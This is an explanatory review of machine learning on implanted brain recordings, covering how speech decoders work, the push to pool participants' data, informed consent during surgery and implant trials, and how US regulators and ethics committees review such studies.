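# Safety, Consent and Data Sharing in Machine Learning on Implanted Brain Recordings

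## Implanted recordings and the models trained on them

An implanted brain-computer interface (implanted BCI) records signals from electrodes inside the skull and turns them into text, speech, movement or commands. It does this with a decoder, a learned model that maps neural signals to an output such as words or cursor movement. Most implanted BCIs are meant for people with severe paralysis. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement), a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury can take away speech or movement while leaving thought largely intact. A decoder can bypass the damaged route from brain to muscle.

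Training a decoder requires neural data, meaning recordings of nervous-system activity and the measures computed from them. The clearest data come from intracranial recording, which is any electrical recording from inside the skull. Only the few people with electrodes inside their skulls can supply these data, and most of them are seriously ill or disabled.

### What the electrodes pick up

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode within a fraction of a millimetre of a cell can register its individual spikes, while one further away registers only the summed activity of many thousands of cells. Getting a better signal therefore generally requires more invasive surgery. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2026) compares the main recording methods by signal quality and invasiveness.

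Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from surface grids, which are sheets of contacts that surgeons lay on the brain. The most useful part of the signal is activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which follows the firing of nearby cells but does not resolve individual ones. Grids mainly sample the exposed crests of the brain's folds. Depth electrodes are thin leads, each with roughly 5 to 18 contacts along its length, that can pass through the folds to structures such as the hippocampus. Surgeons use both to find where a patient's seizures start, and usually remove them after one to three weeks. Some recordings last only minutes because researchers make them during an operation.

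Penetrating microelectrode arrays go into the cortex and pick up spikes. The standard design, the Utah array, has up to 96 silicon needles. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. These devices stay in for years, although scarring, tiny movements of the brain and failing electrodes can degrade the signal. Electrodes placed in blood vessels don't require opening the skull. The best-known example, Synchron's Stentrode, is a long-term implant that sits in a vein near the motor cortex, but its signal is weaker and less specific than that of penetrating arrays.

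Sensing stimulators come from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place leads in deep brain structures, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and a pulse generator under the skin drives them for years. Newer models also record through the same leads. This allows closed-loop stimulation, in which the device adjusts its pulses based on the signals it records. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that current speech implants read from the brain but do not stimulate it. An error in a closed-loop stimulator changes how the device stimulates the brain, unlike an error in a speech decoder, which puts a wrong word on a screen.

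### Patients and volunteers

These recordings come from two groups of people in very different positions. Patients with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease have electrodes implanted as part of their treatment. Taking part in research is additional to that treatment, and the surgeon chooses where to place the electrodes based on clinical priorities. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) describes epilepsy patients as an important population for studying mechanisms and briefly testing decoders, but distinct from the people for whom lasting implants are intended. Most of these patients can talk, so researchers can record their speech alongside their brain activity and know what they said and when.

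Volunteers in implant trials have no medical need for the electrodes. BrainGate, the longest-running academic programme in the United States, tests the long-term safety of Utah arrays in people with paralysis under an investigational device exemption, which is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an unapproved device in people. Many volunteers in speech trials cannot speak intelligibly, so researchers train their decoders on attempted speech, which is speech a person tries to produce aloud even if paralysis prevents it. Inner speech, words said silently with no attempt to speak, is distinct from attempted speech and harder to decode.

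Trial papers refer to volunteers by codes. T12 and T15, both BrainGate participants, appear often because their speech recordings became public benchmarks. T15 is a man with ALS who was 45 when he enrolled in 2023. Surgeons placed four arrays in his speech motor cortex, each 3 by 3 millimetres according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use*. His code does not hide his identity, since the US National Institutes of Health notice *Brain-computer device helps man speak* names him as Casey Harrell. He has agreed to the publication of photographs and videos. Participants who stay out of the press rely far more on their codes for privacy.

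Counts of people with long-term implanted BCIs vary by source and by what is counted. In November 2026, about 120 people in China had a BCI that had been implanted for more than a month, according to Hong Bo, chief scientist at Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, in *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) from the news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). The devices listed in the report include a penetrating implant from the company StairMed, with 42 long-term implantations, and Beinao-1, which rests outside the brain's tough outer membrane, with more than 40. Outside China, Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026 and Synchron reported 10 in November 2025, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report from 脑机新声.

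The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* cites Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher in Utrecht, who estimates around 150 people worldwide. A review of every trial from 1998 to the end of 2023 had found 67 volunteers. The Chinese total and the two companies' figures add up to 151, excluding participants in university trials elsewhere, so 150 is probably too low for the end of 2026.

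A third group has begun to form, made up of patients who receive a BCI as treatment outside any trial. On 13 March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, an implant that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp with a powered glove, and surgeons had carried out 14 commercial implantations by 5 December, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

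### From voltage to text

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in T15's home in enough detail to follow a signal all the way through it and see how a decoder works.

The recording equipment samples the voltage at each of 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second, producing about 7.7 million numbers every second. Software keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 Hz, where spikes show up, and subtracts the noise shared by electrodes on the same array.

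The software then computes two features for each electrode. The first is the number of times the voltage drops below a threshold of −4.5 times that electrode's root mean square voltage, which is a rough count of spikes. The second is the average power in the spike frequencies. The software sums or averages these over bins of 10 milliseconds for cursor control and 20 milliseconds for speech. The speech decoder receives 512 numbers per bin, or 25,600 a second, which is 1/300 of the original stream.

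A neural network turns the features into probabilities of phonemes, the sound units of speech. Until day 600 after surgery, this was a recurrent network, a type that carries a running summary from one time step to the next. Its first layer had separate settings for each day to correct for shifts in the signal, and five larger layers followed. Every 80 milliseconds, it used the latest 280 milliseconds of features to assign a probability to each of 41 classes: 39 English phonemes, silence and a "blank". The team then replaced it with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which is more accurate.

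The blank solves a problem of training. The researchers know which sentence T15 was trying to say but not when he reached each sound. Connectionist temporal classification, the training method used here, gets round this by adding up every possible timing:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{y})} p(\pi \mid \mathbf{x})$$

**x** is the sequence of neural features and **y** is the sequence of phonemes in the sentence. Each path π assigns one class to every time step, and 𝒜(**y**) is the set of paths that give **y** after merging repeats and then deleting blanks. For "cat", the paths K‑K‑blank‑AE‑T and K‑AE‑AE‑blank‑T are both in 𝒜(**y**). Lowering the loss raises the total probability of these paths, so nobody has to mark when each sound begins.

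Language models then help turn the phoneme probabilities into text. A search through a vocabulary of 125,000 words finds the sequences that best fit both those probabilities and one model's statistics about which words tend to follow which. When T15 finishes a sentence, a large language model re-ranks the leading candidates, and the text appears on his screen. A synthetic voice can read it out. In tests where he copied prompted sentences, the word error rate (substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence) fell below 1%, though it is higher in conversation. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a strong language model can produce fluent sentences that the neural evidence only weakly supports, and a listener cannot tell from fluency alone how well a sentence is supported.

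The parts of this system get their values from quite different people:

| Part | What sets its values | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| Spike thresholds and noise filter | A short calibration at the start of each session, with updates through the day | T15, that day |
| Phoneme network | Training on all earlier labelled sentences, then small updates during use | T15 |
| Language models | Large collections of written text | Writers with no link to the trial |
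| Synthetic voice | Recordings from before ALS impaired his speech | T15 |

The labelled sentences in the second row come partly from prompted sessions and partly from T15's own conversations, when he marks the decoded text as correct. The system saves everything he does with it for training later decoders unless he switches on a privacy mode, which is his only easy way to keep conversations with his family at home out of the training data.

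### Why the models push towards pooling

T12's public dataset contains 12,100 sentences from 25 sessions, and T15's contains 10,948 sentences from 45. These datasets are tiny by the standards of speech recognition but large for this field. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that studies with surface grids commonly have fewer than 15 participants and between tens of minutes and several hours of recording. A team cannot simply combine recordings from different people, because the electrodes are in different places in each person. A technology note from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the uniqueness of each person's brain signals among the main obstacles to BCI development.

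Signals also shift from day to day within one person. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) measured the effect by removing the day-specific calibration from a speech decoder, which raised the word error rate by 4.4 percentage points. Making up the difference requires fresh data from the person with the implant, who may tire quickly.

The proposed remedy is pretraining, in which a team trains a model on many people's recordings and then adjusts it to a new user with a small amount of that user's data. In an early experiment with four participants (Makin and colleagues, 2020, included in the survey by He and colleagues), transfer from one participant to another cut the word error rate by up to 36%. That was the best result among selected pairs, on a small fixed set of sentences.

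*A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) is a clear recent example of large-scale reuse of implanted recordings. Its pretraining used about 98 hours of Utah-array recordings from a handful of human volunteers, including T12 and T15, and about 269 hours from monkeys performing movement tasks. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording, which requires no labels, so it hardly matters what the person was doing at the time. Recordings from a study of attempted handwriting were used to train a speech decoder. A participant who agreed to one experiment can end up contributing to models with quite different purposes, and the technique works better with more such recordings.

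T15 used his system at home for 3,801 hours, nearly forty times the 98 hours, though some of that may have been idle time. His research team withholds the neural data and transcripts from those hours to protect his privacy, so nobody can pool them.

In *BrainWhisperer*, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) attach a brain-signal encoder to a large speech-recognition model already trained on ordinary audio. They present this as a path to foundation models for speech BCIs (large general models that others adapt) and acknowledge that it raises neural privacy questions.

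The need for pooling is less clear than its advocates suggest. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, got T15's first decoder working on a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of his attempted speech, and on 125,000 words after another 1.4 hours. Someone with good electrodes in the right place may gain little from other people's data. The case for pooling is stronger for patients who can give only minutes of data, or whose electrodes are in less useful places. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) adds that transfer between tasks, between sessions and between people are different problems, and calls for studies to show how accuracy rises as more of a participant's own data is added. Without such curves, it is hard to check a claim that pretraining saves a participant time.

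Policy has moved ahead of that evidence. The news outlet The Paper reported that Hong Bo named isolated data, missing standards and algorithms that generalise poorly as bottlenecks for the Chinese industry. It also reported that work on a national brain-signal data centre would begin at a Shanghai conference in early December 2026. The centre would have main nodes in Shanghai and Beijing and links to hospitals in other provinces.

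### The path of a recording

Before electrodes are implanted, the participant must consent and an ethics committee must approve the research (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). Two IRBs approved T15's trial, one at Mass General Brigham and one at the University of California, Davis. The FDA's exemption covered the device, and an amendment to it on day 281 let his care partners connect the system without a researcher present. Researchers trained his decoder on his recordings and released some of them in public datasets, which other laboratories used to build models. The improved decoders became part of the equipment he talks through every day.

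Epilepsy patients usually go home without the electrodes, though their recordings may circulate for decades. Trial volunteers keep the implant, perhaps their only quick way to speak, for as long as the hardware works and somebody supports it. Tu (2026), who reviewed the safety of long-term implants, proposes following each recipient from a baseline before surgery to the end of use. Long-term surveillance is currently incomplete, and few data exist from removed devices.

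## Consent to brain recording during surgery, hospital stays and implant trials

Consent to research is valid when four conditions hold. Researchers have given the person the relevant information, including the purpose of the study, its risks and the right to leave it. The person understands that information. They decide voluntarily, without pressure or any threat to their care. They also have capacity, meaning they can weigh the information and reach a decision. A signed form is fair evidence that researchers gave the information, but poor evidence that the other three conditions were met.

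Patients who need electrodes for medical reasons face two decisions, one about the operation and one about the research. Feinsinger, Pouratian and colleagues, in *Ethical Commitments, Principles, and Practices Guiding Intracranial Neuroscientific Research in Humans* (2022), suggest that the decision about research may be more demanding. Patients can judge an operation by what it will do for their own illness, but basic research offers a benefit to society that may be hard to picture. The group belongs to a consortium of more than 30 investigators funded by the BRAIN Initiative, a brain-research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

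The decision also differs by setting. During awake surgery, often to place a deep brain stimulator, the patient lies with their head fixed in a frame and does tasks for researchers for perhaps 20 to 30 minutes. On an epilepsy ward, researchers may visit daily while the patient waits for seizures. In a long-term implant trial, the operation itself is done for research.

### What patients know when they agree

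The extra burden of research during surgery is often easy to explain, though patients may not take the explanation in. For *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, a study of four people with Parkinson's disease, researchers explained in writing and in person that they would use a carbon-fibre probe solely for research and would need up to 30 more minutes.

Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Issues in Intraoperative Neuroscience Studies*, tested what Parkinson's patients remembered about a study they had agreed to join, on how neurons contribute to learning and decision-making. They interviewed 22 patients by telephone an average of 7.8 days after consent, and held follow-up interviews about five weeks after surgery. The consent discussion had covered two risks: infection, because the operation would take longer, and loss of confidentiality. Five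 patients (22.7%) could name at least one. Eight (36.4%) knew that the study was about neuroscience. Of the others, five remembered the tasks but not the purpose, five could not recall a purpose at all, and two thought the research was about Parkinson's disease. Half could describe the protocol, though the interviewers accepted any mention of a task as a description.

Yet all 22 participants knew that the study would not treat them, so none had the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a research procedure is meant as treatment.

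The sample of 22 patients is small, so the 95% confidence interval around 22.7% runs from about 8% to 45%. Patients who forgot a risk after a week may also have understood it when they signed. But patients in this setting need the information later, on the operating table, when somebody asks whether they still want to continue. And 17 of the 22 could not name loss of confidentiality, the risk that continues after the operation. In *Many Parkinson's Research Participants Cannot Recall Study Risks* (2022), Wexler suggests changing the timing of consent. Researchers usually seek it at a clinic visit where patients are already given a lot of information about the surgery. They could telephone later, once the patient has had time to read.

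Peabody Smith, Taiclet and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people for *They were already inside my head to begin with*, between four months and five years after they had taken part in basic research during stimulator surgery. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five had essential tremor and one had dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. Twelve described the decision to take part as straightforward or immediate, and seven had discussed it only with the person presenting the study. Eleven saw little or no added risk, and 13 had no worries about data or privacy.

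Again, nobody thought that the research was treatment, but there were two other problems. The first was that patients had trouble distinguishing the research from the surgery. Surgeons testing a stimulator and researchers both ask the patient to move and answer questions, and one patient admitted to being unsure which questions were for research. Patients who can't tell the two apart don't know which tasks they can refuse without affecting the operation.

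The second is what Peabody Smith and colleagues call a translational misconception, an exaggerated idea of how soon or how directly research will help other patients. Twelve of the 14 hoped that the work would eventually lead to treatments, and some connected it to better stimulator surgery or to relatives who might inherit their disease. Neither study aimed to improve the surgery, although one might eventually contribute to closed-loop stimulation. Helping others was the main reason people gave for joining, so if the research is much further from helping anyone than they believe, their consent is based on a mistake, even though they know they will gain nothing themselves. The interviews raise this possibility but don't measure how common it is, and patients' hopes may have been too vague to be wrong.

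On an epilepsy ward, consent information must cover any research changes to the clinical hardware as well as the research tasks. Feinsinger and colleagues accept that researchers may add microwires to clinical electrodes, use denser arrays or place additional electrodes, provided that the consent process explains this in detail. Published papers usually state only that research did not affect electrode placement. *Dynamic frontotemporal systems process space and time in working memory* used recordings from ten patients at three hospitals. Its methods section includes the standard assurance that surgeons based electrode placement "solely on the clinical needs of each patient", which readers cannot check.

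Implant trials give volunteers far more time to consider the information. Feinsinger and colleagues describe a sequence, often spread over weeks, of early discussions with investigators, a review of risks and benefits with the neurosurgeon, meetings with neuropsychologists and then a formal consent session. However, less information is available. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* cites limited safety data, the complexity of the devices, and researchers and media who pay too little attention to the technology's limits.

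Therapeutic misconception is also easier to fall into in an implant trial than during awake surgery. The BrainGate trial tests safety, but a person with ALS who has seen T15 hold conversations through his implant may reasonably hope for the same. That hope becomes a misconception if the volunteer believes that the trial exists to give them a working voice, or that the team will put their speech ahead of the experiment when the two conflict.

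### The surgeon as investigator

The surgeon who recommends the operation often leads the research that depends on it. *Neurosurgical Patients as Human Research Subjects* (2018), by Winston Chiong, Matthew Leonard and Edward Chang, set out the resulting problems, and the consortium took it as the starting point for its own discussions. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Ethical considerations in human intracranial electrophysiology research using neurosurgical patients* summarises their argument that patients may think their treatment depends on taking part, and so not realise they can refuse. Patients may also be unsure whether someone is advising them as a doctor or as a scientist. Chiong, Leonard and Chang want clinical criteria to decide who becomes a subject. Where the right treatment is open to debate, they would bring in clinicians with no part in the research.

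Interviewers have found that the pressure on patients to take part comes from trust and gratitude rather than threats. In Wexler and colleagues' study, 18 of the 22 patients called trust in the clinical team an important reason for joining. Three had already received a stimulator on one side of the brain, and two of those said they wanted to "give back" to the surgeon, whose first operation had transformed their lives. Ten of Peabody Smith and colleagues' 14 interviewees mentioned gratitude to the clinicians and researchers or a wish to help them. None reported feeling coerced, and none regretted taking part.

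Gratitude is a good reason to join a study, but it is a problem when patients rely on trust instead of information. One patient recalled the team's assurance that the study itself carried no risk, so there was nothing to think about. Longer surgery does carry a risk, as the consent process in Wexler and colleagues' study acknowledged. The four people who declined that study did so mainly because they worried about spending more time in surgery. All the other evidence comes from people who agreed to take part, so it cannot show how easy it was to refuse.

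The consortium opposes barring surgeons from studying their own patients, arguing that the treating clinician may be the person best able to carry out the research and explain its risks, and that a ban might also harm patients. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the point about explaining risks is sound. Several centres use hybrid consent, in which the surgeon introduces the study and its risks, and a non-clinician researcher leads the rest of the discussion and collects the signature.

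There is no agreed method, however. Mergenthaler and colleagues (2021) interviewed investigators about recruitment and consent for intracranial studies and found practices that differed widely. Rules pull in opposite directions as well. Ethicists worry about surgeons seeking consent from their own patients, while some jurisdictions require a physician to take consent for any device study with more than minimal risk. The methods sections of three studies of patients having stimulator surgery illustrate the spread:

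| Study | Who raised it or took consent | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Local Fields in Human Subthalamic Nucleus Track the Lead-up to Impulsive Choices* (Duke) | A member of the treatment team introduced it, then a coordinator from outside the research team gave the details | At an earlier clinic visit or on the morning of surgery |
| *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects* (Massachusetts General) | An independent member of the research team | After the hospital had approved and scheduled surgery |
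| *A Diamond-Based Electrode for Detection of Neurochemicals in the Human Brain* (Mayo Clinic) | Not specified; patients had to be able to discuss the form with their physician | Before surgery, with a compulsory wait of one night |

The Mayo Clinic's overnight wait is short, but it gives patients a chance to change their minds at home, and an auditor can confirm it from two dates. A patient who signs on the morning of surgery has hardly any such chance, even if they first heard about the study weeks earlier.

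On an epilepsy ward, the pressure to take part in research can come from the patient's own determination. In *The human brain*, Qasim (2023) recalls running a third experiment in one day, as a doctoral student, with a woman who was sweating and struggling to follow the instructions but insisted that she could do it. When Qasim asked why she had agreed, she described jaw pain from the tight head wrapping and her longing to leave, and said that she might as well benefit somebody while she was there. An ethics committee had approved the research, and staff had repeatedly told her that she could withdraw. Qasim still wondered whether the promise of helping others had almost coerced her. Stopping would have overridden a choice she had explained clearly, while carrying on meant accepting data from someone in evident discomfort. A consent form cannot resolve that conflict, and much depends on whether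 the person collecting the data, who has a stake in finishing, is willing to suggest a break.

Volunteers in implant trials have no clinical treatment to lose by refusing, so they are freer to decline at the start, but they may come to depend on the implant later. The participant T15 used his system for thousands of hours at home, and only his research team can keep such a system running. Someone in that position still has the formal right to withdraw, but could lose their best means of speaking by doing so. How voluntary participants' consent is during a trial therefore depends partly on what the team owes them when it ends.

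### Capacity that comes and goes

Parkinson's disease and epilepsy can impair thinking, which may affect a decision about research more than one about surgery. None of the investigators in Feinsinger and colleagues' discussions reported using a tool to separately assess patients' capacity to consent to research. They suggested asking patients to state the risks and goals in their own words (teach-back), but few teams did it. Teach-back takes a few minutes and would catch some of the misunderstandings that Wexler and colleagues found a week later.

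Consent during an operation also depends on whether the patient is alert enough to reconsider. Peabody Smith and colleagues say that patients have been off anaesthetic for at least 30 minutes and are already following instructions when research begins. They recommend a brief, standard re-consent at that point, with a real opportunity to stop. One of their interviewees remembered being asked again and almost groaning before saying yes. Another became tired, had a sore neck and began to have doubts, but continued out of a sense of responsibility to future patients. They also propose running experiments only after the surgeon has finished placing the stimulator, to separate the research from the treatment. This makes it easier to refuse, but it keeps a tired patient on the table when the surgeon has only to close the incision.

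A hospital patient's condition can change from day to day with seizures, medication and mood, so consent given before the operation may not reflect what the patient would decide a few days later. The consortium therefore suggests offering patients a chance to withdraw every day and asking clinicians outside the research whether taking part is still appropriate. It also treats repeated postponement as a possible refusal, since the patient may not want to disappoint the team.

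*Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* used recordings from 11 epilepsy patients at the University of Iowa, either under a sedative or asleep. The patients could rescind consent at any time without affecting their care, but nobody can do that while unconscious. Consent to such recordings therefore depends entirely on the conversation beforehand, and a second one afterwards would let patients decide whether the team may keep the data.

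### Which commitments an outsider can check

The consortium's framework groups seven principles under two commitments, protecting the integrity of clinical care and ensuring that participation is voluntary. Investigators wrote it with help from two ethicists and say patients still need to contribute. The table pairs each principle with the evidence an ethics committee or auditor could obtain.

| Principle | What an outsider can check | What depends on the team |
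|---|---|---|
| Care does not depend on taking part | Consent wording, and who took consent and when | Whether people who refuse get the same attention |
| The clinician's role comes before the investigator's | Written disclosure of the dual role | When the surgeon cuts an experiment short |
| Researchers who are not clinicians learn bedside conduct and surgical methods | Training records | How they behave with a tired patient |
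| Science does not influence the decision to use electrodes | Minutes of a meeting of uninvolved clinicians | Number and position of electrodes within the range that clinical judgement allows |
| Consent procedures suit these patients | The protocol, and whether family could attend | The quality of the conversation |
| Consent allows for differences in capacity | Results of a capacity test or teach-back | The decision that a borderline result is good enough |
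| Patients can stop at any time and hear this repeatedly | A log of each offer and answer | Whether anyone notices hesitation |

The fourth principle matters most because it governs what goes into the brain. Surgeons can often justify several positions for an electrode, and one may be more scientifically interesting than the others. Neurologists outside the research can meet to confirm that the patient needs the procedure, but they are less likely to decide where each electrode goes. At some centres every treating clinician works on the research, so such a meeting is impossible. The consortium then encourages patients to consult other doctors, or relies on a data safety monitoring board whose members have no stake in the findings.

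Nobody can verify a surgeon's restraint in a single operation, but it could show up in statistics across many patients. A hospital could compare the number of electrodes, length of surgery and complications of patients who joined research with those of similar patients who did not. Wexler and colleagues ask teams to do part of this by tracking complications across intraoperative studies and comparing them with standard care.

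A dispute at Mount Sinai, a New York medical centre, shows how much an outside reviewer can learn from documents, although it concerned brain tissue rather than recordings. Doctors took research biopsies from the prefrontal cortex of patients who were having deep brain stimulation surgery. In an internal report, FDA reviewers wrote that "investigator-physicians are abusing or exploiting the trust of their patients", according to the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Brain biopsies on vulnerable patients at Mount Sinai set off alarm bells*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How a class reporting project exposed ethical problems* dates the review to 2019 and says that part of the issue was the consent form's promise of "the same amount of tissue loss" as in the standard procedure, a claim that outside experts strongly disputed. The public could not compare that promise with what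 surgeons did, as the FDA could, until journalists obtained 3,500 pages of records after a two-year legal battle.

The reporters found no evidence of physical harm among the more than 410 people enrolled. Mount Sinai's *Obtaining Prefrontal Cortex Biopsies During Deep Brain Stimulation Adds No Risk* (2025) announced a study by its own researchers that found no increase in adverse events or cognitive decline. That result is relevant to the biopsies' safety, but it does not settle whether patients received a true account of what surgeons would remove and why, which their consent depended on.

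### A person who can answer only through the decoder

A decoder has to be trained after surgery, so a volunteer cannot use it to consent to the implant. The participant in *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* could make only slow vertical eye movements after a brainstem stroke at age 16. He consented with eye signals, and his legal guardian consented in writing. He could answer only yes or no, so other people had to think of every question, including any he would have liked to ask.

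*Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a woman who was paralysed and unable to speak when she joined a trial in Utrecht in 2015. She communicated with an eye-gaze device and blinks, and the team used a consent procedure designed for people with severe communication impairments.

Consent is especially hard to establish if the illness later leaves the participant unable to communicate with their eyes as well. The decoder is then their only way to communicate, and the people who built it are the ones asking whether they want to continue. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* treats consent to medical treatment as one of the legal situations in which decoded speech could have serious consequences, and examines how design choices might make such speech more or less acceptable.

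A decoded yes would first need a known error rate. Suppose an examiner asks yes-or-no questions with known answers, and the decoder gets a fraction *a* of them right. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, *n* decoded answers of yes in a row give these odds that the person means it:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{n}$$

At 80% accuracy, one yes gives odds of 4 to 1, which is far too weak for a decision about brain research. Five yeses in a row give odds of 1,024 to 1.

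A decoder that has drifted towards yes will make the same mistake all five times a question is asked, so the answers are not independent. The examiner can expose this bias by reversing the question, so that yes means "continue" on half the trials and "stop" on the other half. A biased decoder will then give contradictory answers. The examiner's voice is another source of error, since hearing speech can falsely activate a BCI (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025, *Don't put words in my mouth*). A pause between the question and the period in which the decoder listens would reduce that risk.

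The answer should also come from the simplest signal available, with no language model to complete it. The Utrecht participant could open an escape window by attempting to tap her fingers until her brain activity had stayed raised for more than 7.6 seconds. Such a signal is slow for conversation but well suited to a decision, because it is hard to produce by accident. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) argue that only some speech decoders draw on signals that carry communicative intent, an intention to communicate. Only those decoders could support consent, since a person can think of a word without meaning it as an answer.

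A reliable yes given through a brain-computer interface (BCI) shows only that the person chose yes. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* questions whether BCI responses are evidence of the understanding that consent requires. The examiner would have to test that understanding with a mix of true and false statements about the study, covering points such as whether it will treat the disease and whether the person can leave. Someone outside the research team should choose the statements and keep the raw decoder output for others to inspect.

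Refusal should require less evidence than agreement. A single decoded "stop" should pause the session while someone checks, because pausing by mistake loses some data, while wrongly decoding a "yes" means doing research on a person who has refused.

Consent needs to be renewed as illness progresses, and the best time to plan this is while the participant can still communicate without the implant. ALS impairs thinking as well as movement in some people, so repeating the original form is not enough. At enrolment, the volunteer could record which changes should end their participation, name someone to speak for them and agree on dates for renewing consent. While the participant can still answer with eye signals, the team could also compare those answers with the decoder's. This would provide evidence of the decoder's reliability that cannot be gathered once the eye signals fail. At each renewal,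 the team should ask separately about the experiments and the device. If one question covers both, a person who wants the research to stop may say yes to keep the device they use to communicate.

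## What ethics committees and device regulators review

Two bodies must agree to a study before researchers can ask anyone to accept an experimental implant. In the United States, the FDA decides whether researchers may put an unapproved device into people, and an ethics committee decides whether the study treats participants acceptably. BrainGate2, the current BrainGate trial, shows how the two bodies divide the work and which questions neither answers.

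### Two approvals for one implant

The sponsor, the person or organisation responsible for a trial, applies to the FDA for an investigational device exemption. FDA's *IDE Approval Process* lists implants among the devices that can pose a significant risk. A study of a significant-risk device needs approval from the FDA and from an ethics committee for each site. The reviews are independent and can run at the same time, but no site can enrol anyone until it has both approvals. If the FDA does not respond within 30 days, the sponsor may treat the application as approved.

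FDA reviewers concentrate on the device. The agency's nonbinding 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation recommends that sponsors describe every module and chart each algorithm's inputs and outputs. Other headings cover sterility, electrical safety, wireless links, software and animal studies, but none concerns privacy or the sharing of recordings. The federal regulation *FDA action on applications* (eCFR) lists the grounds for refusing a study, including unjustified risk, unsound science and inadequate consent. The FDA could therefore object to a consent form that misdescribed data sharing, though the guidance's headings don't prompt reviewers to check for this.

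The ethics committee works under the Common Rule, the US policy on federally supported research with people, published in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The FDA has parallel rules on consent and committees. A committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It must find that the risks are reasonable, the choice of participants is fair and the consent process is sound. It doesn't need a member who understands machine learning, and any expert it invites cannot vote.

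| Question | FDA | Ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Could the implant injure the participant? | Yes, using bench, animal and earlier human tests | Yes, against the expected benefits |
| Is the consent adequate? | Can refuse the study if not | Approves the form and can observe the discussion |
| Does the team protect the recordings? | No heading in the BCI guidance | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| What will other teams train on the recordings? | No | Only through the form's statement on future use |

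BrainGate2 has one exemption, number G090003, but its papers list approvals from several committees. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) lists approvals from Stanford, the University of California, Davis, Emory and the Veterans Affairs health system in Providence. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* adds Brown University and Mass General Brigham. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required a single committee for most US studies that span several institutions. Studies approved before 21 January 2019 stay under the older rules unless their institutions move them to the new ones. BrainGate2 may be one of these, as it has been on the public trial register since June 2009.

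*Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, another BrainGate2 paper, describes further oversight, including local clinical oversight committees with an independent medical monitor, a data safety monitoring board and collaboration with an NIH neuroethics group.

Changing how people use a device can also change what it records. Card and colleagues report that after the amended exemption let T15's care partners connect his system, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours on the days he used it. As a result, far more of his private conversation could become training data.

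### Separating research risk from clinical risk

When a patient already has electrodes for treatment, the ethics committee weighs only the risks that the research adds. A memory task recorded through the clinical electrodes on an epilepsy ward adds fatigue, time and exposure of the patient's data. The committee does not count the risk of opening the skull, because the patient would have the surgery anyway. The Common Rule encourages this kind of study by directing researchers to use procedures that patients are already undergoing, where appropriate.

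A research task that adds nothing to a patient's clinical surgery may qualify as minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. If the study also belongs to a type on a federal list, one experienced reviewer can approve it without a meeting, although only the full committee can reject it. Extra microwires or 30 more minutes of surgery add risk and make a full committee meeting much more likely. For a trial volunteer such as T15, who had surgery only for the study, the whole operation counts as research risk.

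The risk that research adds is often too small to measure. Suppose 3% of operations lead to a serious complication and research raises the figure to 3.2%. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a hospital would have to compare about 118,000 research participants with as many other patients. Even a rise from 3% to 5% would take about 1,500 in each group. A hospital can therefore use complication rates to detect a dangerous programme, but not to confirm that the added risk is small. Committees have to rely on judgement and on the surgeon's account of what the patient needed. If scientific interest influenced where the surgeon placed an electrode, part of that electrode's risk came from the research, but the committee will have counted all of it as clinical.

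*Premotor cortex* attributes all potential risks to the parent trial and none to its own study of how people plan words. That is reasonable for surgical risk, since the arrays were already in place, but less so for privacy, because a new experiment can reveal something about a participant that earlier ones could not. Under the same exemption, Kunz and colleagues tested whether a decoder could pick up participants' silent counting, and they posted the neural data publicly.

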